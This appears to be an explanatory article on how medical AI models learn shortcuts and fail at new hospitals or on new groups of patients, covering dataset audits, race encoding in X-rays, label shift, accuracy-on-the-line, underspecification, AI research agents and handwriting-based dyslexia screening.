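The geometric skew affects a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights must grow as the dataset grows, probably because a larger sample contains more of the hard examples.

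Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients have a marker that matches their diagnosis and 50 have one that contradicts it. A classifier that uses only the sign of disease needs weights large enough to classify the hardest of the 1,000 cases correctly. If it also uses the marker, the marker adds to the correct score for the 950, and the sign must be sufficient on its own only for the other 50, who include fewer hard cases. The sign must also outweigh the misleading marker for those 50, but the total weight can still be smaller, so the classifier uses the marker.

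Let r be the size of the weights that the sign would need for the exceptions alone, divided by the size it would need for everyone. If the marker takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. If the marker is reversed at a new hospital, a patient's score moves by 2w, which is at least 1.2. That is enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong one of −0.2. When exceptions are as common as matches, r is close to 1 and w is close to 0.

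The statistical skew arises because training happens in small steps. At the start, every example has about the same penalty, so the first steps change the marker's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the marker matches the label. This factor is 0.9 when p = 0.95 and zero when p = 0.5. Over later steps, the marker's influence relative to the sign's shrinks, but only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that relative influence requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 units to 1,000,000.

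Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a marker that matched the label and one with a marker that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the data's geometry stayed the same, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the marker. This happened with both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Their proofs cover only linear models, and they expect deep networks to fail in further ways.

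### Looking for shortcuts before training

Developers can check a dataset for likely shortcuts before training a model to predict its labels. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y, measured by their mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | A). Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

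Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. Image year, height and width had the highest combined scores, each with a utility of about 0.05 and a detectability of 0.86 to 0.89. Age came next in utility, at 0.035, but its detectability was only 0.11. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces, perhaps of the camera or clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they inserted an artificial marker with a similar utility and reversed its meaning in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the marker was perfectly visible and its meaning was completely reversed.

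The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes an earlier skin model that had learned to associate clinicians' ink marks with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when the marks were in the picture. Rulers can mislead a model in the same way, because cancer clinics use them to track the growth of tumours. The new tool, G-AUDIT, would miss rulers if nobody had recorded them as an attribute. It also cannot tell a shortcut from a real risk factor such as age, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge each attribute it flags.

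### Race in medical images

Models could use race as a shortcut if they can recognise it in an image, and Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that they can. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on outside datasets. Radiologists generally cannot do this. The obvious proxies explained little of the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough. The networks also succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

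Researchers still disagree about what the networks detect. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of their performance to non-biological differences between the images, but Gichoya and colleagues found no such feature that explained it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the distribution of grey levels is enough to predict race, without any anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, did not generalise well between institutions and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics.

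None of this proves that a model uses race to diagnose disease. A common test takes a network trained to detect disease and retrains only its last layer to predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that a positive result proves little, because a network's inner layers carry a great deal of information that its last layer may not use. On CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset, a disease model retrained this way predicted the three racial groups with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. A network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned race as a diagnostic shortcut, reached 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75.

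Glocker and colleagues also compared the errors that disease models make in each group. In MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray dataset, their model wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients who did have a finding. When they resampled the test patients so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence, the rates became 21% and 20%. Most of this gap therefore came from the make-up of the test set. After resampling in CheXpert, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients who had it (72%) than in White patients who had it (78%). They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they could not rule out a weak effect.

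*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 299 chest X-ray models. No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC in either dataset. At a shared threshold, however, false-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores. The models were all tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent. According to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, models also encode demographic information from retinal and skin images, and a correction that closes a gap at one site may not hold at another.

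### Cameras, scanners and image quality

Models can use differences in equipment as a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues trained a network that told the two departments apart without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model built for this one hospital could have learned to predict pneumonia partly by recognising the machine. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

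New equipment can also cause errors even when the choice of equipment has no connection with the disease. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this with ordinary photographs. They added a line to one colour channel of every training image and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. The network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. The line had never helped to predict the label, but the network used the same colour channel to recognise objects, so the brighter line changed its scores.

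In medicine, differences between laboratories can be larger than differences between tissues. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes PathoROB, a test of 20 models that analyse microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biological class. When the testers tied centres to labels, the models that had picked up more of the technical differences between centres made more errors.

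Poor image quality is a separate problem, because a blurred image may no longer show the sign of disease. The prostate model did worse on poor scans. Training on more of these scans would help if the model had seen too few of them, but it could not restore lost detail. Developers sometimes also remove detail by shrinking images. Zech and colleagues reduced their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, a common practice that they warn removes useful findings and can make a model rely more on cues such as hospital markings.

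### Labels that record local practice

A model can also fail because its label means something different at the new site. The Dynamic Criticality Index is a set of four neural networks that predict whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care at various times over the next 6 to 30 hours. The inputs include age, vital signs, laboratory tests and drugs. The networks had AUROCs of about 0.95 on data from many hospitals. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) applied them to 29,037 admissions at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which had supplied none of the original data.

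| Networks | AUROC at Children's National | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from many hospitals | 0.493 to 0.545 | 0.7% to 0.8% |
| Rebuilt on local data | 0.906 to 0.944 | 58% to 72% |

The rebuilt networks used the same inputs and methods, so the original choice of inputs was not the problem. Patel and colleagues blame the label, which records where a child was, not how ill the child was. A child's location depends on free beds, staff and local rules. Children's National sends to intensive care every child under three who needs continuous drugs to open the airways, and every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Elsewhere, a child in the same condition might stay on an ordinary ward and so get a different label. This change in how the inputs relate to the label is called concept shift.

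Local rules probably do not explain the whole failure. The sickest children go to intensive care in any hospital, so a model that recognised severe illness should have done better than chance. The hospitals may also have recorded drugs or missing tests differently. Rebuilding the networks would have fixed either problem, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

Another reason the rebuilt networks' AUROCs are high is that most children stay where they are. Only 3% of admissions involved a move from a ward to intensive care, and some inputs, such as the lubricants that ventilated children receive, reveal who is already in intensive care. For the 124 test patients who moved to intensive care, the networks predicted the move 73% to 81% of the time, at thresholds that gave 95% sensitivity overall.

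Diagnoses can reflect local practice too. In the Mount Sinai dataset, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two datasets. Glocker and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that doctors may systematically miss a disease in some group. Those patients would then be labelled healthy, the model would learn the mistake, and a test with the same kind of labels would score the model's wrong answers as correct. Resampling the data cannot fix this, so someone has to re-examine the images and relabel them.

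### Small groups and disease that looks different

Training minimises the average penalty, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the training data. A change to the model that lowers the average penalty by 0.01 for everyone else and raises it by 0.30 for this group still lowers the overall average, because 0.98 × 0.01 is more than 0.02 × 0.30.

Such conflicts need not arise if the disease looks the same in every group. Glocker and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-CXR scans, only 4% of which came from patients who identified as Asian. Its AUROC for fluid around the lungs was 0.90 for Asian patients and 0.89 for White patients. That 4% still amounted to 4,248 scans, and the model could learn most of what it needed from the other patients because fluid presumably looks much the same in any chest.

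Skin conditions are harder because colour is part of the diagnosis. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin may look purple or brown on dark skin. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is rarer in people with dark skin, but a larger share of their melanomas occurs on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. Pictures of melanoma on pale backs and legs do little to prepare a model to recognise these cases.

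The G-AUDIT analysis of ISIC 2019 included skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.424 but a utility of 0.000, so knowing it does almost nothing to predict which lesions are malignant. This makes it an unlikely shortcut in this dataset. A model trained on these images could still work less well on dark skin, because utility would also be close to zero if nearly all the patients had pale skin, and a model can miss cancers on dark skin if it has had too few examples. To check for this, researchers have to measure sensitivity for each skin type, with enough cancers in each.

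### What more data of the same kind can cure

More data from the same source helps a model estimate that source's patterns more precisely, but does not change the patterns. In the worked example, the marker is right for 95% of home patients whether the dataset contains a thousand people or a million, so the best rule for home patients still fails elsewhere. The skews that Nagarajan and colleagues describe also persist as long as the proportion of exceptions stays the same. In their duplication experiment, the model trained on the larger dataset was less reliable.

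More data of the same kind does not solve the problems of unfamiliar equipment and local labels either. Data from a million more admissions to other hospitals would not reveal the rules for intensive care at Children's National, and more images from one camera do not prepare a model for images from another. If doctors keep making the same diagnostic mistake, the extra labels they provide will contain it too.

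A shortage of examples, by contrast, can be fixed by collecting more data, provided the group appears in the data at all. Suppose 2% of the images in a collection show lesions on dark skin, and 5% of those lesions are cancers. Ten thousand images would then include only 10 such cancers, too few to learn from, while a million would include 1,000. The group would still count for only 2% of the average penalty, but a flexible network could now learn what the disease looks like on dark skin. If the clinics that supply the images see no patients with dark skin, more images from them will not add any such cancers.

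## Does a better score at home predict a better score elsewhere?

Developers usually choose between candidate models by internal validation. On many datasets, the models that do best at home also do best elsewhere, but researchers disagree about how far to rely on this pattern. Choosing by internal validation looks unwise if a shortcut can raise a model's score at home and lower it at another hospital.

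### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to compare accuracy at home with accuracy elsewhere. For each dataset, they trained many models on data from the same source, varying the design, settings, training time and number of examples. They tested each model on held-out data from that source and on data from a different one, then plotted it as a point, with home accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy elsewhere on the vertical. They scaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the step from 98% to 99% larger than the step from 50% to 51%.

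When each model's accuracy on new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original test data, the points lay close to a straight line for most of the datasets. For 1,060 models that classify small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it accounted for 98.4%. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same lines as deep networks. Models trained on a smaller random sample of the photographs were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the same line. Most of the lines ran below the diagonal, which means that models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new data.

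Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical case in which such a line arises. Suppose cases and non-cases form two round clouds of points. At the new site, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many inputs,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home).

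If α/γ is 0.7, accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% at home become about 72%, 88% and 95% elsewhere, and the models' ranking stays the same. The proof requires the random shift to be independent of what the models have learned. Losing a shortcut violates this condition, because the models that rely on it most lose the most accuracy.

If models' scores at a new site rise linearly with their scores at home, the best model at home is also the best choice for the new site. Miller and colleagues state this condition themselves, and their one medical dataset did not meet it.

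### Equal scores at home

The task in that dataset, Camelyon17, is to detect tumour in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strongly varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

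D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out home data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a true sign of disease and a hospital marker each give the right answer for 90% of home patients. A model that uses the sign then gets the same internal score as one that uses the marker. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the first model still scores 90%, but the second falls to 50%. Scores on home patients would not reveal this difference, however many patients were tested, and which model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights.

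Some of the spread in Camelyon17 may arise because images from the same slide resemble one another, so a test set with thousands of images can hold far fewer independent examples. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with photographs, accuracy on the new data varied more.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

A straight line could also mean that the test did too little to penalise reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that this flaw affects most of the leading benchmarks used to compare ways of making models robust. Ordinary training often performs best on these benchmarks. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is reliable only if the shortcut's link with the label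 reverses or becomes weak enough in the new data.

In the earlier worked example, the marker was right for 95% of home patients and the true sign for 80% of patients everywhere. If the marker is still right for 90% of patients at the new hospital, a model that follows it is more accurate in both places than one that follows the true sign, and the benchmark shows accuracy on the line. The model that follows the true sign does better at the new hospital only if the marker's accuracy there drops below 80%. To find data in which a marker's reliability does change, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

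The straight lines are still informative. Many real changes of site probably leave the shortcuts in place, and a hospital facing one of those would be right to choose the model with the best home score. But a hospital rarely knows in advance which kind of change it faces.

### Searching for the patients whom better models fail

Even where the line holds overall, it may not hold for every kind of patient. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, devised a method, OODSelect, that searches new data for large groups of examples on which better home models do worse. For chest X-rays it worked as follows:

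1. They trained 1,800 varied models on four public X-ray collections to separate images with any abnormal finding from images with none, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from those collections.
2. They ran the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, and recorded which images each model got right.
3. They fixed a subset size, say 10,000 images, and looked for the subset of that size with the lowest correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the subset. There are far too many subsets to try one by one. The program therefore gave each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights in small steps, with a penalty when their sum strayed from 10,000.
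4. They used 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose its settings, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

The table gives that correlation for several subset sizes, along with results for random subsets and for the images that models most often got wrong.

| Images in subset | Share of new data | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
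| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On a subset of 30,000 images, choosing the model with the best home score would be close to the worst policy, though it looks safe from the bottom row alone.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the result more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 6% comes from a benchmark of sketches, and the 75% is the subset of 55,000 X-rays, rounded down. In that X-ray subset the correlation is only −0.46, so home accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the differences between models. Models that do better at home tend to do worse on it,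 but the correlation does not show that the best model does worst. Ghassemi's description fits the subsets of up to about 40,000 images (56%) much better, since the correlation there is still −0.97.

### Could the search create the effect?

A search this powerful would find a large subset on which the weaker model wins even if the models' errors were random. Suppose model A is right on 80 of 100 new images and model B on 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56 images, only A on 24, only B on 14, and neither on 6. If we remove 11 of the 24 images that only A got right, B leads by 70 to 69 on the remaining 89, although nothing systematic separates those images from the ones removed.

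The main protection is to test the subset on models that played no part in the search. If the errors were independent, a new pair of models would show no such reversal. In the X-ray data the reversal carried over to the unused models, and Salaudeen and colleagues still found it when the search and the test used different families of network, though its strength changed. A procedure that manufactured reversals should also have done better on the sketches, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 250 of 3,929 images.

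In the example of A and B, only 14 of the 89 images favour B, and most of the others make no difference. Similarly, a smaller set of images probably causes the reversal among the 55,000 X-rays, and the search then adds neutral images for as long as the average stays negative. The large percentages therefore do not mean that the better models fail three quarters of patients.

Mislabelled images, as well as shortcuts, could cause a reversal that carries over to new models. If an X-ray shows disease but is labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out bad labels and general difficulty by testing the images that models most often got wrong, and found much weaker correlations. For subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 images, however, those correlations were still between −0.30 and −0.44, so mislabelled images may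 explain part of the effect. Radiologists could settle this by rereading the selected images.

The make-up of the subset offers only weak clues to the cause of the reversal. One category of abnormality in the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset than in the full data (68% against 61%), and the mix of sexes and races also differed. The share of images without a finding was almost the same (39% against 38%), so a simple change in prevalence does not explain the reversal. The search also scored the same images it chose, so it is unclear whether new patients of the same kind would show the same reversal.

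Salaudeen and colleagues also tested 944 models on the tissue data in which Miller and colleagues had found no precise line. For two new hospitals, the overall correlations were 0.99 and 0.80, but the rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, were 0.81 and 0.48. A wide spread from very poor to very good models can produce a high correlation even if the order is jumbled among the few good candidates a developer has to choose between.

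### Simple and complex models in intensive care

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) examined such a choice in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, using 94,458 intensive-care records from Boston and 25,062 from Dresden. They trained six kinds of model on 28 routine measurements, such as heart rate and blood tests, and tested each at both hospitals. The simplest were logistic regression, which gives each measurement one weight, and a single decision tree. Two additive models fitted a separate curve to each measurement. The most complex were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network.

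| Outcome | AUROC lost, Boston to Dresden | AUROC lost, Dresden to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.061 (logistic) to 0.102 (neural network) | 0.065 (logistic) to 0.115 (neural network) |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.150 (logistic) to 0.201 (XGBoost) | 0.008 (logistic) to 0.089 (neural network) |
| Readmission within 72 hours | 0.043 (logistic) to 0.092 (XGBoost) | 0.012 (decision tree) to 0.096 (neural network) |

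In Boston, XGBoost had the best home score for all three outcomes, but it never came first after a transfer. For predicting death, it beat the better additive model by less than 0.01 at home at either hospital, and that additive model did best in both directions of transfer. Choosing a model by its home score would have improved performance very slightly at home and reduced it by a larger amount elsewhere.

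The losses for length of stay look uneven between the two directions partly because of how Bohlen and colleagues measured them. They subtracted a model's home score from its score at the other hospital, and long stays were harder for all models to predict in Dresden. The best local model scored 0.737 there and 0.784 in Boston. Logistic regression trained in Dresden lost only 0.008 when tested in Boston, but it still scored at least 0.05 below the best model trained in Boston.

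Some measurements meant different things at the two hospitals. Dresden probably recorded 21%, the oxygen level of room air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. Models trained in Boston linked low values to a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden linked them to a lower risk. Both simple and complex models learned these conflicting patterns, so the patterns cannot explain why the complex models' scores fell more. Bohlen and colleagues infer that the complex models also learned subtler patterns specific to each hospital, but they did not identify any.

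A hospital with enough records of its own may not need data from elsewhere. When Bohlen and colleagues predicted deaths in Dresden, adding the Boston data stopped improving logistic regression after about 500 local patients. That point came at about 1,250 patients for the additive model and about 4,250 for XGBoost.

Two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule against complex models, and the 25 test results behind each comparison all reuse the same patients. The study also covers only tables of measurements, where logistic regression can compete with complex models, as it can't on raw X-rays. On the photographs that Miller and colleagues tested, simple and complex methods fell on the same line relating scores at home to scores elsewhere.

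### Models built by AI research agents

Software agents increasingly choose models by writing the code, training candidates and keeping whichever scores best. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four such agents 15 medical prediction tasks, with 12 hours for each attempt. Five of the tasks tested the finished models on a different group of patients, hospital or period. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 1, then divided each result on these tasks by the score on a matching task without such a change.

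| Shift | Simple baseline keeps | Agents' models keep |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths, later period | 99% | 97% to 103% |
| Deaths in intensive care, new hospitals | 99% | 99% to 100% |
| Breast cancer recurrence or death, registry to trial | 100% | 85% to 99% |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 52% | 41% to 63% |
| Sepsis, new hospital, with 500 local patients for training | 65% | 34% to 67% |

The general coding agents, Codex and Autoresearch, had the best average scores across the benchmark and also beat the two specialised research agents on all five shifts. At this coarse level, the agents that did better at home also did better elsewhere. However, a hospital could not have predicted from home scores that a sepsis model might keep only half of its advantage over guessing while a mortality model kept all of it. The simple baseline lost about as much on sepsis, so the agents' methods probably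 did not cause the drop.

The agents built a separate model for each task, so the percentages compare different models rather than one model tested in different settings. For deaths in intensive care and for the later period, both models were tested on the same patients, so the comparison is fairly clean. The two sepsis models were tested on different patients, and the one for the new hospital was trained on 20,336 patients instead of 32,268. Part of the sepsis loss may therefore come from harder cases or less training data.

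Underspecification also appeared at home, where two models that predict readmission of diabetes patients had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.671 but average calibration errors of 0.6 and 15.4 percentage points. The agents' stated goal was to maximise the AUROC, which does not measure calibration. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the goal for this task, the mean calibration error fell from 17.2 points to 1.6 and the AUROC barely changed.

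The agents rarely looked for weaknesses unprompted, and checked results by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments. In the four tasks on deaths in intensive care, scores were lowest for the oldest third of patients in every valid experiment. The average gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084, and the simple baselines had gaps of similar size.

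## Does a test based on handwriting or reading carry over to another writing system?

Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty in reading and spelling words, and dysgraphia is a lasting difficulty in producing written text. Specialists diagnose both through long individual assessments, so researchers have built models that screen for them using a photographed page, recorded pen movements or eye movements during reading. Almost all of these models cover a single writing system, which is a script and the way it maps to language.

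As of late 2026, no published study appears to have trained a dyslexia or dysgraphia model on handwriting in one script and tested it on another, so the evidence on transfer is indirect. *AI-driven approaches for dysgraphia diagnosis using online and offline handwriting data* (Fallah, ZandiyeVakili and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies published up to April 2024 and lists language-specific models among the field's main problems. Transfer depends largely on which features of the handwriting a model uses.

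### Images, pen movements and spelling errors

A scanned page shows only the finished writing. *Towards Accessible Learning* (Vydeki, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) lists irregular spacing, uneven letter shapes and fluctuating letter size among the visible signs of dysgraphia. Some of these signs occur in very different scripts. For example, Chinese children with dyslexia also vary the size of their characters more than other children do. But a network has to learn what normal variation looks like, which differs between scripts. A Latin "l" should be taller than an "a", while Chinese characters should all fill squares of the same size.

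A digital tablet also records the writing process, storing the pen's position, pressure and tilt many times a second, even while the pen hovers above the surface. Jolly (2025), in *Motor Aspects of Handwriting Acquisition and Developmental Dysgraphia*, explains that beginners speed up and slow down repeatedly within a stroke, whereas skilled writers make each stroke in one movement. This sign of skill does not depend on which letter a child is writing. The time the pen spends in the air is linked to handwriting problems in both Latin and Hebrew script, but the normal amount must depend on how often the script requires writers to lift the pen.

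Spelling errors depend most on the writing system. An English-speaking child may write "sed" for "said", a misspelling that matches the sound of the word. In Turkish, where each letter stands for one sound, a child who can hear the sounds has few chances to make that kind of mistake. Some models for English detect reversed letters, such as "b" for "d", which have no direct counterpart in Chinese.

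### How four writing systems differ

| | Hebrew | Latin | Devanagari (used for Hindi) | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | right to left | left to right | left to right | left to right, or top to bottom |
| Joining | letters mostly separate, even in handwriting | separate in print, joined in cursive | a line along the top joins the letters of a word, and consonants can merge | separate characters |
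| Strokes | usually one or two per letter | usually one to three per letter | several per letter, plus vowel signs | from one to more than 20 per character |
| Mapping to sound | letters mainly for consonants, with most vowels left out | letters for consonants and vowels, regular in Turkish and irregular in English | consonants carry a vowel that added signs can change, fairly regular | each character stands for a syllable and usually a unit of meaning |

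If the new script runs in the opposite direction, horizontal pen movements are reversed, and if its characters are joined differently, the number of pen lifts changes. A developer could correct for either. But a difference in how the script represents sound changes which mistakes are possible, and adjusting the measurements can't make up for that.

Research on handwriting recognition, where the task is to read the text, gives some idea of how much scripts differ for an image model. *Language-Agnostic Visual Embeddings for Cross-Script Handwriting Retrieval* (2026) reports a test of whether models could match handwriting in one language to text with the same meaning in another. SigLIP 2, a general model of images and text, correctly matched 41% of items from Spanish handwriting to English text, but only 2% from Chinese handwriting to English text. Guessing would have given less than 1%. A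 shared script does not guarantee transfer either. *Cross-Lingual Learning within Arabic Script for Low-Resource HTR* (2026) cites work on printed text in which transfer between Arabic and Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, made recognition worse.

### A Hebrew study with 17 diagnosed students

Mor and Dardeck (2020), in *Applying Deep Learning to Specific Learning Disorder Screening*, tried to detect learning disorders from photographs of handwriting. At a high school in Bat Yam, Israel, 152 students aged 15 to 18 left old notebooks in one of two sealed boxes. One box was for students diagnosed with a specific learning disorder (a problem with reading, writing or mathematics), and 17 students used it. The notebooks yielded 497 page images.

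The researchers took MobileNetV2, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and replaced its last layer. They randomly split the page images into 447 for training and 50 for validation, then trained the network for 25 rounds. Accuracy on the 50 validation pages peaked after round 21, so they kept that version. On the same 50 pages, they reported an AUROC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 92%.

The most serious problem is probably leakage, with pages by the same student in both the training and validation sets. Students supplied about three pages each on average, and Mor and Dardeck describe splitting the images at random, without grouping them by student. If a student supplied three pages and one landed in the validation set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set. With two pages per student, the chance is 90%. The paper does not report how many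 students had pages in both sets, so the overlap is an inference from the described method.

Handwriting is distinctive enough to identify people, so a network could learn to recognise the writers instead of the disorder. A network that recognised every writer but had learned no signs of learning disorders could label almost every validation page correctly, by repeating the label it had learned for that writer. It would have no basis for labelling a student at another school. The AUROC of 0.89 could reflect signs of the disorder, recognition of the writers or both.

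Choosing the best of 25 rounds on the validation pages adds a smaller bias. Each page accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, so part of the peak at round 21 may be luck.

The reported figures also do not fit the formulas in the paper. An accuracy of 92% on 50 pages means four errors, and no split of four errors into misses and false alarms gives both the reported positive predictive value of 0.94 and the reported sensitivity of 0.89. All the figures do fit if the software averaged each measure over the two classes and calculated the AUROC from yes-or-no answers. In that case, the four errors were either all misses or all false alarms. For example, they could have been four misses among 18 pages by diagnosed students, a sensitivity of 78%. This reconstruction would also mean that the 17 diagnosed students each supplied at least ten pages, so their handwriting was almost certainly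 in both sets.

Splitting the data by student would have prevented the leakage, but a test set containing a tenth of the students would have included only one or two with a diagnosis. The sample was too small to test sensitivity on any single held-out set. The labels are also uncertain because the students were anonymous, so nobody could check that they had used the right box.

Mor and Dardeck write that their results cannot be generalised beyond "this specific Hebrew speaking population". They recommend testing the method on other alphabets and writing systems, and collecting a much larger set of handwriting samples, because they regard the size of the training set as the most important factor. Their study shows that a network small enough to run on a phone can tell these pages apart, but it provides no evidence about Hebrew writers at other schools, let alone writers of English or Chinese.

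Other studies may have the same leakage. Vydeki and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy on Malay handwriting, using 249 images from 83 children. They split the data by image and do not mention keeping each child's three images together. Leakage could have a larger effect in *DyslexiaNet* (İleri, Altıntop and colleagues, 2025), a Turkish study that recorded eye movements with electrodes beside the eyes. The researchers cut recordings from 36 children into 6,000 ten-second pieces, about 170 per child, and do not mention splitting by child. Their network classified 99.96% of the pieces correctly from horizontal eye movements, and AlexNet, a general-purpose network from 2012, reached 99.94%. Both networks may have reached such high accuracy by recognising individual children.

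### Chinese, Japanese and Hindi

*DysDiTect* (Liu, Wang and Tong, 2024) avoided this leakage. The study used dictation tests of 96 Chinese characters from 1,064 Cantonese-speaking children in grades 2 to 6, of whom 483 had diagnosed dyslexia. One part of the model summarised the image of each character, and another combined the 96 summaries in order. The researchers assigned 851 children to training, 106 to validation and 107 to the final test. Using handwriting alone, the model reached an AUROC of 0.912, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 86%. It detected 24 of 28 dyslexic children in grades 2 and 3, but only 14 of 20 in grades 4 to 6.

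These figures may be slightly high, because Liu and colleagues compared 16 versions of the model on the same 107 children and highlighted the best. The dictation task also comes from the set of tests that psychologists used to diagnose the children, so the model's input overlaps with the evidence used to label them.

Much of DysDiTect's success may come from how many characters a child wrote correctly. In grade 2, children with dyslexia wrote an average of 21 characters correctly, and the other children averaged 43. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, ranking children within a grade by this number alone would give an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the grade. The images contain clues to this number, because testing stopped after eight wrong two-character words in a row, which left the remaining boxes blank, and some scans still showed the examiners' ticks and crosses. The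 model may therefore work largely as an automatic marker of a Chinese spelling test. It is built for these 96 characters in this order, so it could not assess an English page without new data and training.

Mistakes also have to be interpreted differently in Chinese. Someone who forgets a character may have to leave a blank, because they may not be able to guess it from the sound as they could an English spelling. Even practised adults forget characters. *A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting and the OpenHandWrite_Toolbox* (2026) describes widespread "character amnesia" among people who now type more than they write by hand. A dictation model used on older students or adults would have to distinguish this kind of forgetting from dyslexia.

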